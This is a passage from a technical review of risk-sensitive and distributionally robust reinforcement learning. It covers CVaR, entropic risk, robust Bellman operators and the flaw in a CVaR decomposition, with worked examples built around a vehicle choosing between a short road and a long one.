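The adversary's budget also applies to each policy separately, not to the environment as a whole. The adversary makes crashes more likely when the agent evaluates the short road, but can do nothing when it evaluates the long road. Maximising CVaR therefore differs from listing the plausible environments first and preparing for the worst of them.

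The theorem translates α into a size of error, but it gives no reason to expect real modelling errors of that size or shape. A reviewer of *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* for the machine-learning conference NIPS found the constraint on errors unintuitive and asked whether it had a realistic interpretation or just made the mathematics easier. Chow and colleagues replied that relating it rigorously to a statistical model of parameter errors would take further work.

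### Entropic risk and a price on deviations

CVaR puts a hard limit on how much the probabilities may change. The entropic risk measure instead lets the adversary choose any change that keeps impossible outcomes impossible, at a price. For a caution parameter β > 0, it is

ERM(G) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)].

The exponential makes low returns count for more. The measure has its own dual form:

ERM(G) = the lowest value over Q of { E_Q[G] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P) }

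The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(ω) log(Q(ω)/P(ω)), measures how far Q is from the nominal distribution P. It is zero when the two are equal. The adversary chooses Q to lower the mean return, but it incurs a penalty for moving away from P, and a larger β reduces that penalty. The adversary does best by multiplying each nominal probability by exp(−βG) and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

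| β | Worst-case crash probability, short road | Mean return there | Penalty | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 3.65 | 2.42 | 6.07 |
| 0.02 | 0.156 | −7.11 | 9.67 | 2.56 |

The long road scores 5 at every β, so the agent switches to it when the short road's score falls below 5, at a β of about 0.014. At β = 0.01, the short road's mean return under the worst-case probabilities is only 3.65, but the agent still takes it because the penalty raises its score above 5.

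Entropic risk is not coherent, because doubling all returns does not generally double the score. The related entropic value at risk is coherent, because it replaces the penalty on KL(Q‖P) with an upper limit of −log α. At α = 0.1, this limit allows a crash probability of about 0.735 on the short road, compared with 0.2 under CVaR, and the score falls to about −71. The same α can therefore mean very different amounts of caution under the two measures.

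Osogami extended the dual form of entropic risk from single outcomes to sequences of decisions. He showed that maximising expected exponential utility, which leads to the same policy as maximising entropic risk, is equivalent to a robust problem in which an adversary can change the transitions but incurs a Kullback-Leibler penalty for each change. (His formula gives the penalty factor as the caution parameter β, but by his definition it should be 1/β.) The equivalence holds because the divergence between two distributions over trajectories is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. CVaR's cap on the whole trajectory does not split into separate caps for each step in this way.

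In *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) proved a more general equivalence for discounted problems. They showed that applying a convex risk measure, such as entropic risk, to the value of the next state at every step is equivalent to solving a "soft" robust problem, where the adversary may choose any transition probabilities but incurs a penalty. If the penalty is zero inside an uncertainty set and infinite outside it, this becomes the usual robust problem. They recommend the soft version when nobody has specified an uncertainty set, but the designer still has to decide which changes matter when choosing the penalty and its weight.

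### The robust Bellman operator

An agent that learns from one step to the next needs a rule that protects it at every step. The robust Bellman operator T updates a guess v of the value of each state by looking one step ahead, as the ordinary Bellman equation does, but under the worst transition probabilities in an uncertainty set:

(Tv)(s) = max over a, min over p in 𝒫(s, a), of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

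𝒫(s, a) is the set of allowed distributions over the next state s′. Applying T repeatedly leads to the same solution v* from any starting guess.

For v* to be the best worst-case mean return, the uncertainty set must be (s, a)-rectangular, which means the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action independently of all the others. A set defined by a single unknown friction coefficient isn't rectangular, because ice on one bend then implies ice on the next. According to Grand-Clément, even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

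A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, requires independence between states but lets the actions within one state share their uncertainty. Suppose two bridges lead to a goal worth 10, and exactly one of them is closed. An agent that always takes the same bridge has a worst-case mean of 0, while one that chooses by tossing a coin has a mean of 5 whichever bridge is closed. The operator for s-rectangular sets therefore has to maximise over randomised choices. If this set were made (s, a)-rectangular, both bridges could be closed at once, and no policy could guarantee a mean above 0.

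The agent's and the adversary's memory also matters. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) examined different combinations of the two in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*. With (s, a)-rectangular sets, the robust Bellman equation holds for every combination. With some s-rectangular sets, it fails when the environment is unknown but fixed, because an agent with memory can learn which environment it is in and do better than the equation implies. They also warn that an adversary that is too weak misses relevant changes, while one that is too strong makes the agent prepare for unrealistic scenarios.

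Nested CVaR is one instance of this operator. Take as the uncertainty set

𝒫(s, a) = all distributions p with p(s′) ≤ P(s′ | s, a) / α for every s′.

This is the CVaR envelope again, now with next states as the outcomes. The inner minimum is therefore a CVaR, and the operator becomes

(Tv)(s) = max over a of CVaR at level α of [r(s, a, S′) + γv(S′)].

Osogami proved this equivalence for a finite number of steps and allowed random costs, with the same cap on how much more likely each cost may become. In *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) connected a broader class of step-by-step risk measures to distributionally robust decision processes, including models with unbounded costs and infinitely many steps. According to the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), they extended Osogami's result to spectral risk measures, which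 are weighted averages of CVaR at different levels.

An agent that uses nested CVaR therefore solves a robust problem without explicitly defining an uncertainty set. Other algorithms define the set directly and can give it a different shape.

### How the factors compound

Nested CVaR limits the adversary separately at each step. At α = 0.5, the adversary can make each transition up to twice as likely, so over ten steps a trajectory can become up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Under static CVaR at the same α, the entire trajectory can become at most twice as likely.

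Suppose a vehicle drives over ten patches of road and its score drops by 1 each time it slips, with no discounting.

| Nominal chance of a slip on each patch | Mean return | Static CVaR, α = 0.5 | Nested CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | −6.23 | −10 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −1.70 | −2 |

In the first row, nested CVaR assumes a slip on every patch, an event with a nominal probability of 1 in 1,024. Chow and colleagues call the nested approach very conservative for this reason.

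But the nested score fits the second row well. Changes such as worn tyres or a heavier load last for the whole episode, and they might double the chance of a slip on every patch from 0.1 to 0.2. The mean return is then −2, exactly the nested score. Static CVaR at α = 0.5 gives −1.70, which is too optimistic. The change lies far outside the static envelope because a trajectory with ten slips becomes 1,024 times as likely. Only a static α of 1/1,024 or less would formally cover it.

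In practice a much larger α would be enough, because static CVaR at α = 0.3 is −2.16, already below the true mean of −2. The floor holds for any change inside the envelope, but it can also hold for changes outside it, so a cautious agent may do better in a changed environment than the theorem guarantees.

### If the simulator never crashes

Suppose the simulator leaves out crashes, so the short road always returns 10 there. Its CVaR is then 10 at every α, because multiplying a probability of zero by 1/α still gives zero. The agent takes the short road no matter how cautious it is. If the real crash probability is 0.06, the agent's mean return is 3.4 instead of the 5 it could have had.

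More generally, if every policy has a deterministic return in the simulator, CVaR equals the mean for every policy and a cautious agent behaves like a risk-neutral one. Nested CVaR and entropic risk don't help either. The Kullback-Leibler penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives probability to an outcome that was impossible in the simulator.

The same problem can arise by bad luck when crashes are rare. With a crash probability of 0.02, there is a 13% chance that 100 training trips include no crash. An agent that relied on such a sample would also calculate a CVaR of 10.

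Adding randomness to the simulator can restore the protection. With a simulated crash probability of only 0.005, the agent would choose the long road at any α below 0.11. But the designer must already suspect that crashes are possible. Even simple action noise can fall outside the envelope. For example, if a fault occasionally sends a vehicle down the short road after it has chosen the long one, choosing the long road carries a crash risk that it didn't have in training.

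### If the change hits the long road

Suppose the long road instead returns 6 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1, the latter when roadworks delay the vehicle. Its mean return is still 5. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −4, above the short road's −12, so the cautious agent takes it. After training, the roadworks become permanent. The delay is now ten times as likely, which is just within the envelope, and the agent gets −4, the lower bound given by the long road's CVaR. The short road is unchanged, so its mean return is still 7.8.

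The theorem holds here, but caution is still the worse choice by 11.8. CVaR gives a lower bound on each policy's mean, but a policy with a higher bound can have a lower mean in the environment that occurs. In effect, the agent assumes that whichever road it takes will be the one that deteriorates. Caution beats risk neutrality only if the change hurts the policies that looked risky in training more than the ones that looked safe, and CVaR does not ensure this.

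### If the change creates new outcomes

In training, the original long road always returned 5, so its CVaR was 5 at every α. If a landslide now sweeps the vehicle away with probability 0.02, for a return of −1,000, the mean return falls to 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −15.1. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst return that has a positive nominal probability, and it can never go below that. It therefore cannot account for a new and worse outcome, or for a known crash whose penalty has become ten times as large.

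A total-variation uncertainty set does include new outcomes, but the designer has to state what they would cost.

An experiment by Chow and colleagues suggests that a cautious policy can still help with changes that reweighting does not cover. A vehicle had to cross a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. With probability 0.05, a move took it to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. Chow and colleagues calculated a risk-neutral policy and a policy for CVaR at α = 0.11 on the original map. They then made 20 new maps by moving each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, and ran each policy 20 times on every map.

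The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 of the 400 runs, and the cautious one in only 5. On successful runs, the cautious policy had a cost about 4% higher, 18.878 against 18.137. Yet a moved obstacle causes collisions in cells that used to be free, and no reweighting of the original trajectories includes those collisions. The cautious policy probably did better because random moves already made it dangerous to pass close to an obstacle, so it kept its distance, which also helped when obstacles shifted by one cell. The result doesn't show how the policy would handle an obstacle that landed in the middle of its route. The experiment also did not use a learned return distribution, because the planner was given the exact map and movement probabilities.

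## Why is the worst tail of the whole return hard to optimise?

An agent that maximises the mean return can choose its best action from the current state alone, because the rewards it has already collected stay the same whatever it does next. Under static CVaR, which is applied once to the whole return, the best action can also depend on those past rewards, because they partly determine whether the episode falls in the worst fraction α. The plan with the best CVaR at the start can therefore require an action that the agent would reject if it recalculated CVaR partway through. This problem is called time inconsistency.

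### A plan that the agent would abandon halfway

Suppose the vehicle has to drive along a main road before it reaches the junction of the short and long roads. With probability 0.1 it meets a traffic jam, which costs 20. Otherwise the drive costs nothing. The short road again returns 10 with probability 0.98 and −100 with probability 0.02. The long road has roadworks, so it returns 6 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1. There is no discounting, and α = 0.1. The vehicle has four possible plans:

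| After a jam | After a clear drive | CVaR of the whole return |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Long | −12.2 |
| Long | Long | −15 |
| Short | Short | −28.4 |
| Long | Short | −30.5 |

Under the best plan, the jammed trips are exactly the worst tenth of all trips. CVaR is then their mean return, which is higher on the short road (7.8) than on the long one (5). But if a jammed vehicle recalculates CVaR at the junction for the rest of the trip, it gets −12 for the short road and −4 for the long one, so it abandons the plan and takes the long road.

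The best plan also requires remembering whether there was a jam. A policy that sees only the junction achieves −15 at best. Most policy-gradient methods for CVaR search only among policies that see just the current state, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*.

### The best CVaR at every step

The risk-averse version of IQN recalculates in this way at every step, always at the same α, and RC-DSAC does the same within an episode. In general, these agents optimise neither static CVaR nor nested CVaR.

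Adding a bypass at the start that avoids the junction and always returns −18 illustrates this. The step-by-step agent accounts for taking the long road later, so it scores the main road at −15 and chooses it over the bypass. Nested CVaR scores the main road at −20 − 4 = −24, because it assumes a jam and then, separately, the worst tenth of outcomes on the long road.

| Policy | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
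|---|---|---|
| Main road, then short after a jam and long otherwise | −12.2 | −32 |
| Main road, then always long (step-by-step agent) | −15 | −24 |
| Bypass | −18 | −18 |

The step-by-step agent ranks second in both columns. Muni and colleagues credit the general result to Lim and Malik (2022), who showed that distributional methods of this type learn a policy that is optimal for neither objective. Lim and Malik's work is part of a line of research that fixes this problem by letting the agent track the return collected so far.

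The two objectives guard against different adversaries. Under the static objective, making the jam certain uses up the adversary's budget, so the crash probability stays at 0.02 and it makes sense to be risk-neutral after a jam. Under the nested objective, the adversary can make the jam certain and also raise the crash probability to 0.2.

A designer who expects a limited amount of trouble per run would choose the static objective, and one who expects a fault that affects every step would choose the nested one. The nested objective can lead to a much lower mean return if the fault never occurs. In the nominal environment, the best static plan has a mean return of 3.28, while the bypass returns −18 on every trip. The step-by-step agent's scores are still valid lower bounds on its mean return, but for either adversary another policy has a higher bound.

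### Changing the risk level along the way

Chow and colleagues tried to optimise static CVaR by letting the risk level change during the episode. They started from a decomposition that holds for any fixed policy:

CVaR(α) of the return = the lowest value over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) × CVaR(αξ(s′)) of the return if s′ comes next

Here ξ(s′) is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state s′. The factors lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1. In the example, the adversary multiplies the jam's probability by 10, so the risk level after a jam becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1, which corresponds to the ordinary mean. Under the decomposition, the vehicle therefore correctly stops being cautious once it is in a jam.

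To find a policy, Chow and colleagues added the current risk level y to the state and repeated the update

V(s, y) = max over a, of { r(s, a) + γ × min over ξ, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }.

The computer stores V on a grid of risk levels and interpolates between them. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the size of the rewards. A single table also seemed to contain the best policy for every starting α. On the jam example, the method gives the correct answer, −12.2. Several later algorithms adopted the method, including a planner for automated vehicles, and *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* extended it to cases where it is uncertain which environment the agent is in.

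### A promised 100 and an actual 0

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the method can choose a bad policy however fine the grid is. In their counterexample, the agent starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and α = 0.5. In s₂ it always gets 200. In s₁ it chooses among three actions:

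- a₁ is a large gamble. A return of −600 with probability 0.25 and 600 with probability 0.75 reproduces the values that Hau and colleagues report.
- a₂ always returns 0.
- a₃ returns −100 or 400 with equal probability.

The adversary chooses a weight w, the new probability of starting in s₁. The risk level in s₁ is then also w. The table gives each action's value for three choices of w.

| Action in s₁ | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | Lowest value over all w |
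|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| a₂ | 150 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 125 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Best action for this w | 150 | 100 | 300 | 100 |

The CVaR of an action is the lowest value in its row, so the agent should choose a₃, whose CVaR is 50. But the method of Chow and colleagues first finds the best action for each w, which gives the bottom row, and then takes the minimum of that row. This minimum is 100, at w = 0.5, where a₁ and a₂ tie for best. The method therefore picks one of these two actions, both of which have a true CVaR of 0. It does not select a₃ for any w, although a₃ is the only optimal action for starting levels between 0.375 and 0.6875.

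The error is in the order of the maximum and the minimum. In the bottom row, the agent can see the adversary's choice and respond to it. But there is no real adversary, and the minimum over w only calculates the CVaR of a policy that is already fixed, so the agent has to choose its policy first. Choosing first can never give a higher value than choosing second, and it gives the same value only if the problem has a saddle point, which Chow and colleagues assumed is always the case.

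According to Hau and colleagues, larger stakes in a₁ can make the loss arbitrarily large, and similar failures can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1. The decomposition still correctly evaluates a fixed policy that ignores the risk level. They found that a similar published decomposition for entropic value at risk fails even at this easier task.

A decomposition of VaR, however, does work for finding the best policy, because its formula contains a maximum over risk levels instead of a minimum. This maximum can be swapped with the maximum over policies without changing the result.

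Chow and colleagues used this method to plan the cautious route in their obstacle experiment. Because of the flaw, that route may not have had the best CVaR. The low failure count is still valid, because they measured it by running the policy.

### Why the calculation misses its own worst case

Hau and colleagues proved that the method fails, and Godbout and Durand (2025) examined why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. In the counterexample, the method's policy takes a₁ in s₁ if the risk level is above 0.5, and a₂ otherwise. The method calculates that the level will stay at 0.5 after the first step, so the agent takes a₂. Its return is then 0 or 200 with equal probability, so the true worst half consists entirely of zeros.

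To reach this worst case, the adversary would have to double the probability of s₁, which would raise the risk level there to 0.5 × 2 = 1. But the policy prescribes a₁ at level 1. The calculation therefore uses a₁ in the case that is worst for a₂, and never evaluates a₂ on its own worst outcomes.

Godbout and Durand turn this into a general condition. Starting from the reweighting of whole trajectories that gives the true CVaR, one tries to assign a risk level to every point along every trajectory. The assignment has to satisfy three constraints:

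1. The level starts at α and ends at α times the trajectory's total reweighting factor.
2. At each step, the levels of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, average to the current level.
3. At each assigned level, the policy prescribes the action that the agent actually took.

The calculated value equals the true CVaR if such an assignment exists for at least one optimal reweighting. Otherwise it is too high. In the counterexample, the first two constraints require a level of 1 in s₁, but the third requires a level of at most 0.5. A policy that ignores the risk level automatically satisfies the third constraint, so the method evaluates such policies correctly.

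Some policies that do depend on the risk level also pass. For example, a policy that takes a₃ at levels of 0.5 and above, and a₂ below that, has a calculated value of 50, which is also its true CVaR. But an algorithm that searches for the highest calculated value will choose the incorrect value of 100 over this correct value of 50.

Even with a better algorithm, no policy that depends only on the state and the current risk level can be optimal for all starting levels. In the counterexample, the best action in s₁ is a₂ for a starting level of 0.25, a₃ for 0.5 and a₁ for 0.75. Godbout and Durand calculated that the risk level on arrival in s₁ is 0.5 under all three optimal policies. A single policy that was optimal for all three starting levels would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same risk level. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each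 risk level of interest.

### Remembering the return instead

Bäuerle and Ott (2011) had already found an approach that avoids the adversary. It uses another formula for CVaR:

CVaR(α) = the highest value over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − G, 0)] }

The number η is a target for the return G, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For a fixed target, the agent can minimise this average one step at a time if it knows how much of the target remains. The designer then compares the results for different targets and keeps the best one. Choosing the agent's behaviour and choosing the target both maximise the same objective, so their order doesn't matter. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample does not affect this approach.

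In the jam example, the best target is −10. After a jam, the vehicle still needs a return of 10 to reach it. The short road misses this by 110 with probability 0.02, an average shortfall of 2.2, while the long road has an average shortfall of 5. After a clear drive, the vehicle can lose 10 and still meet the target, so the long road has no shortfall, while the short road has an average shortfall of 1.8. The vehicle therefore takes the short road after a jam and the long road otherwise. Since a jam has probability 0.1, the overall average shortfall is 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22, and the formula gives −10 − 0.22/0.1 = −12.2.

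Remembering the remaining target also separates the cases that conflict in Godbout and Durand's proof. In their counterexample, the best targets for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 0, 200 and 600. The agent reaches s₁ with a different remaining target in each case, so one table can store a different action for each.

However, the remaining target is continuous and, unlike a risk level, has no natural limits. Muni and colleagues describe two further difficulties. First, the agent receives its whole score at the end of the episode, which makes it hard to learn which action caused a shortfall. Second, the Bellman update leads to the right answer only if the initial guess belongs to a narrow class of unbounded functions. Learning algorithms usually start from bounded functions, but the update's only bounded solution is zero everywhere, which is uninformative.

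Their solution is to pay out the score gradually. Let z be the return so far minus the target, rescaled at each step for discounting, and let z₋ = max(−z, 0) be the current shortfall. After a reward r, the agent receives

r̃ = z₋ − (r + z)₋,

which is the reduction in the shortfall. In the jam example with a target of −10, a jam brings an immediate −10. The short road then brings either +10, which cancels the shortfall, or another −100 for a crash. These payments add up to the same final score as before, apart from a constant that depends only on the initial target. The new update converges to the right solution from any bounded starting guess.

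A computer still has to round z to a grid. Always rounding down gives a lower bound on the best CVaR, and always rounding up gives an upper bound. With grid spacing Δ, the guaranteed error of each bound is at most

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α).

This guarantee requires a very fine grid when the agent discounts future rewards only slightly and is highly risk-averse. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the bound allows an error of up to 990 times the grid spacing. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, guaranteeing an error below 1 would take about 200,000 grid values for every state, although the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

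Muni and colleagues tested the method on a robot crossing a small map. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and each crater a penalty of 10, and the robot sometimes moves in the wrong direction. With 5,000 grid values, they calculated policies for α between 0.01 and 1 and ran each one 10,000 times. More cautious policies entered fewer craters, and at small α they had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. A version that learned from experience without knowing the map mostly agreed with the exact planner. It was less reliable for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches from a corridor near the craters to a longer, safer route. The method has so far been tested only with tables, not neural networks.

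Distributional learners can use the same memory. In 2025, Ávila Pires and colleagues developed a form of distributional dynamic programming that adds this memory to the state and solves a broad class of problems, including optimising static risk measures. In 2026, Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz introduced a distributional Bellman equation for static risk, but according to Muni and colleagues, it still gives the score only at the end.

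### Learning from the worst episodes

Policy-gradient methods avoid the Bellman equation by running complete episodes and adjusting the policy directly to raise the CVaR of the returns. The basic version learns only from the worst fraction α of episodes, so at α = 0.05 it discards 95% of its data.

Optimising the worst tail may also discard the episodes the agent most needs to learn from. Greenberg and colleagues (2022) called this problem "blindness to success". Suppose a vehicle stays in the garage on 80% of its trips, for a return of 0, and on the other 20% takes a road that always returns 5. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes were all spent in the garage and have the same return, so they give the agent no signal for changing its policy. Driving on half of the trips would not raise CVaR either, since the worst tenth would still be zeros. CVaR starts to rise only when the vehicle drives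 on more than 90% of its trips, so small improvements to the policy have no effect on it, even though driving always gives a higher return.

One remedy, which Greenberg and colleagues used, is a risk curriculum. Training starts with little or no caution and gradually adds more by lowering α. At α = 1, the vehicle benefits from every additional trip. Once it drives almost every time, lowering α does no harm.

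Return capping, the method of Mead and colleagues, keeps all the episodes but treats any return above a cap as equal to the cap. The target formula shows why this can work. Since max(η − G, 0) = η − min(G, η), it can be rewritten as

CVaR(α) = the highest value over η of { (1/α) E[min(G, η)] − (1/α − 1)η }.

For a fixed η, maximising CVaR therefore means maximising the mean of the capped returns. With a cap of 5, the vehicle that drives on 20% of its trips has a capped mean of 1, and each additional trip on which it drives raises that mean. Successful episodes affect the objective again, but the agent gains nothing by raising a return beyond the cap.

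The cap is hard to choose because it should equal the VaR of the best policy, which the agent has not found yet. Using the current policy's VaR instead would set the cap to 0, and the vehicle would again learn nothing. Muni and colleagues call the capping a heuristic and offer their own update as an alternative. Because z changes predictably, their algorithm can use each observed transition to update every grid value at once, as if the episode had started with a different target.

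These methods use the data better, but they do not make disasters more frequent in it. If each trip on the short road has a 0.02 probability of a crash, a batch of 100 trips contains two crashes on average, and an estimate of CVaR at α = 0.02 from that batch uses only the two worst episodes.

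## How can doubt about the environment itself be built into the learner?

A designer who picks α for a cautious agent indirectly picks a set of changed environments. The designer can instead specify the changes directly, by stating which transition probabilities, next states or returns may differ after training and by how much, and then train the policy against the worst of them. Some of these methods need a learned return distribution. Others store only a mean value for each action, and they show how much protection an agent can have without learning a distribution.

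### A divergence ball becomes a standard-deviation penalty

The derivation in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation* begins with an uncertainty set around the nominal trajectories. Let P₀ be the nominal distribution over trajectories ω, and let the return G(ω) have mean μ and standard deviation σ under P₀. The set contains every distribution P whose χ² divergence from P₀ is at most δ:

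D(P‖P₀) = Σ (P(ω) − P₀(ω))² / P₀(ω) ≤ δ

The lowest mean return in this set follows in four steps:

1. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the change in the mean is Σ (G(ω) − μ)(P(ω) − P₀(ω)).
2. Each term is the product of (G(ω) − μ)√P₀(ω) and (P(ω) − P₀(ω))/√P₀(ω).
3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of the sum is at most the product of two square roots. The first is σ and the second is √D, so the mean can fall by at most √δ × σ.
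4. The mean falls by exactly this much if P(ω) = P₀(ω) × (1 − √δ (G(ω) − μ)/σ). This distribution makes a trajectory more likely the further its return lies below the mean.

Writing λ for √δ, the worst-case mean is therefore

μ − λσ,

which is the mean-minus-spread score from the two-road example. (The paper prints the penalty as δσ, but its own Cauchy-Schwarz step gives √δ × σ.) The agent's switch to the long road at λ ≈ 0.18 corresponds to a radius δ of about 0.033. The worst distribution at that radius has a crash probability of 4.5%, the same threshold at which CVaR switches.

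The formula is exact only if the distribution in step 4 has no negative probabilities, which means that no return lies more than σ/λ above the mean. The paper proves equality under the stricter condition that no return lies more than σ/λ from the mean in either direction, which is possible only for λ up to 1. For larger λ, μ − λσ is still a lower bound on the worst-case mean, but it can be very loose.

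The third road from earlier returns at least 5 and occasionally 105. Its score at λ = 0.5 was 0, but even the worst reweighting, which removes the lucky trips, leaves a mean of 5. An agent that solved the robust problem exactly would therefore be indifferent between the third road and the long road. The penalised agent strictly prefers the long road only because its score approximates the robust objective.

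Computing the score requires σ, which a critic that learns only the mean can't provide. The researchers estimated σ as the standard deviation of the learned quantile values for each state and action (the printed formula leaves out the division by the number of quantiles). For continuous actions, they built on truncated quantile critics (TQC), a relative of SAC with several distributional critics of 25 quantiles each. TQC pools the critics' quantiles for the next state and drops the highest ones, because neural-network critics tend to overestimate. The actor then maximises the average of μ − λσ over the critics, plus SAC's usual bonus for randomness. For discrete actions, the researchers used the same score with QR-DQN.

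The score uses only two numbers from each distribution, and a critic that outputs a mean and a standard deviation would provide both, so the method does not depend on the shape of the tail. The penalty affects only the choice of action, while the critics keep learning the ordinary returns of the resulting policy. The agent therefore recalculates the penalty in every state, much like the step-by-step CVaR agents. The researchers describe the formulation as a heuristic and do not prove that it converges.

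### Walking robots with the wrong mass

The researchers tested the penalty on three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They trained every agent at a relative mass of 1, then varied the mass from 0.5 to 2 and averaged the reward over 20 trajectories. The baselines were SAC and TQC with λ = 0. Any gain over TQC comes from the penalty, and TQC's gain over SAC comes from its critics.

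With a suitable λ, the penalised agent was more robust than SAC on all three robots. The best λ was about 5 for Hopper and about 2 for Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the researchers tried no value above 2, and too strong a penalty lowered the average reward. As a rule of thumb, they suggest a larger penalty when the ratio of the mean return to its variance is small. This ratio was about 10 for Hopper, 50 for Walker2d and 100 for HalfCheetah.

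Two things limit what one can conclude from this. First, the researchers identified the good values of λ from the curves for changed masses, which someone deploying a robot would not have. Second, on Hopper and Walker2d the penalty also made training more stable and raised the average reward, which the researchers could not explain. Part of the higher reward at other masses may therefore come from better training rather than lower sensitivity to mass, although the paper also plots each curve relative to its own maximum.

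The third limit is that the derivation motivated the penalty but does not explain why it helped. The physics in these simulators is deterministic, so the spread in an agent's returns comes mostly from the starting position and the agent's own random actions. A robot of twice the mass moves differently after the same action, and its trajectories have zero probability at the normal mass, so no χ² ball around the nominal trajectory distribution contains the heavier robot's distribution. The penalty may have helped because an agent that avoids states where its own random actions matter a lot also avoids states where a different mass matters a lot.

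On two simpler tasks, CartPole and Acrobot, the researchers varied the length of a pole and compared the penalised QR-DQN with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. They report similar gains in robustness. They also found that the agent needed the penalty in both training and testing to do well. With the penalty only in training, it did well near the training length but poorly with longer poles. With the penalty only in testing, it lost less reward as the pole grew, but its reward was low throughout because it chose actions that its training had not prepared it for.

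### Two values for every state

A return distribution can also lead to a robust problem in which the set of changed environments follows from the way the agent stores the distribution. Achab and Neu (2021), in *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming*, reduced the distribution for each state and action to two returns, Q₁ with probability α and Q₂ with probability 1 − α. One update works as follows:

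1. Apply the distributional Bellman equation, which gives a mixture of two returns for every possible next state and action.
2. Sort these returns from worst to best.
3. Set Q₁ to the mean of the worst fraction α, and Q₂ to the mean of the rest.

Among all pairs of returns with these probabilities, this pair is the closest to the full mixture in the 2-Wasserstein distance, which compares quantiles by their squared differences. Repeated updates converge to a single solution, where αQ₁ + (1 − α)Q₂ equals the ordinary mean return. QR-DQN is not guaranteed to recover the mean. With a single quantile, for example, it would learn a median.

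Achab and Neu proved that Q₁ is also a worst-case mean, in an imaginary environment with twice as many states. Each state has a bad and a good version, and the agent cannot tell which one it is in. An adversary chooses the transition probabilities for both versions, but their average, weighted by α and 1 − α, has to match the nominal environment. The adversary can therefore make transitions from the bad version worse only by making those from the good version better. Q₁ is the lowest mean return it can cause from the bad version, and Q₂ is the highest from the good one. The theorem covers deterministic policies and some random ones. The method of Chow and colleagues instead has to add a continuous risk level to the state.

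The guarantee is weaker than the word "robust" might suggest, because Q₁ is never below the static CVaR of the return at the same α, as Achab and Neu also showed. The adversary here can do no more than the static CVaR adversary, so the two-value agent accounts for no change that an ordinary CVaR calculation leaves out.

Their control algorithm has a stricter limitation. It works only if every available action has the same mean return, so the designer must first solve the ordinary problem and delete all actions that are not optimal. The algorithm then uses risk only to choose among actions that are tied on mean return. In the example of the two roads, the designer would delete the long road, because its mean is 5 and the other road's is 7.8, and only one road would remain.

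The paper's example is such a tie. It has two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, one action earns 1 and stays there, and the other earns 0.5 and leads to either state with equal probability. In the second state, staying earns 2 and the random action earns 2.5. Both actions have a mean return of 2 from the first state and 4 from the second. At α = 0.5, always taking the random action gives Q₁ = 1.5 and Q₂ = 2.5 from the first state, while always staying gives a certain 2. Within 20 updates, the safe algorithm found the policy of always staying. Achab and Neu assumed full knowledge of the environment and did not test the policies in a changed one.

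### Moving the returns instead of their probabilities

The sets so far only reweight outcomes that already happen in training, whereas a Wasserstein ball can shift the outcomes themselves. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures*, Coache and Jaimungal (2025) placed such a ball inside a nested risk measure, so that the agent guards against both bad luck and an incorrect model at every step. They work with costs, but the same idea applies to returns.

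A distortion risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles, ∫ w(u) VaR(u) du. For CVaR, the weight w(u) is 1/α up to level α and zero above it. The robust version is the lowest value of this average over all distributions whose quantiles VaR′ satisfy

∫ (VaR′(u) − VaR(u))² du ≤ ε².

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives the answer here too. For a cautious measure, whose weights never rise with u, it is

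original score − ε × √(∫ w(u)² du).

For CVaR the square root is 1/√α. At α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the robust score is 3.16 below CVaR, which gives −15.2 for the short road and 1.8 for the long one. The ball allows the long road to return less than 5, which no reweighting could do. But if the designer uses the same ε everywhere, the ball lowers both scores by the same amount, whatever the original distributions are, so the agent's choice never changes.

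Coache and Jaimungal regard an additional restriction as essential for decision problems: the changed distribution must keep the mean and variance of the original one. The long road's return then cannot change at all, because its variance is zero. The short road's can. However large ε is, its CVaR stays at or above

μ − σ√(1/α − 1) = 7.8 − 3 × 15.4 = −38.4,

compared with −12 in the nominal environment. In the limit of a large ball, the robust measure is again a mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The restriction makes the ball useful for comparing actions, but it also removes the protection against new outcomes on a road that always gave the same return in training.

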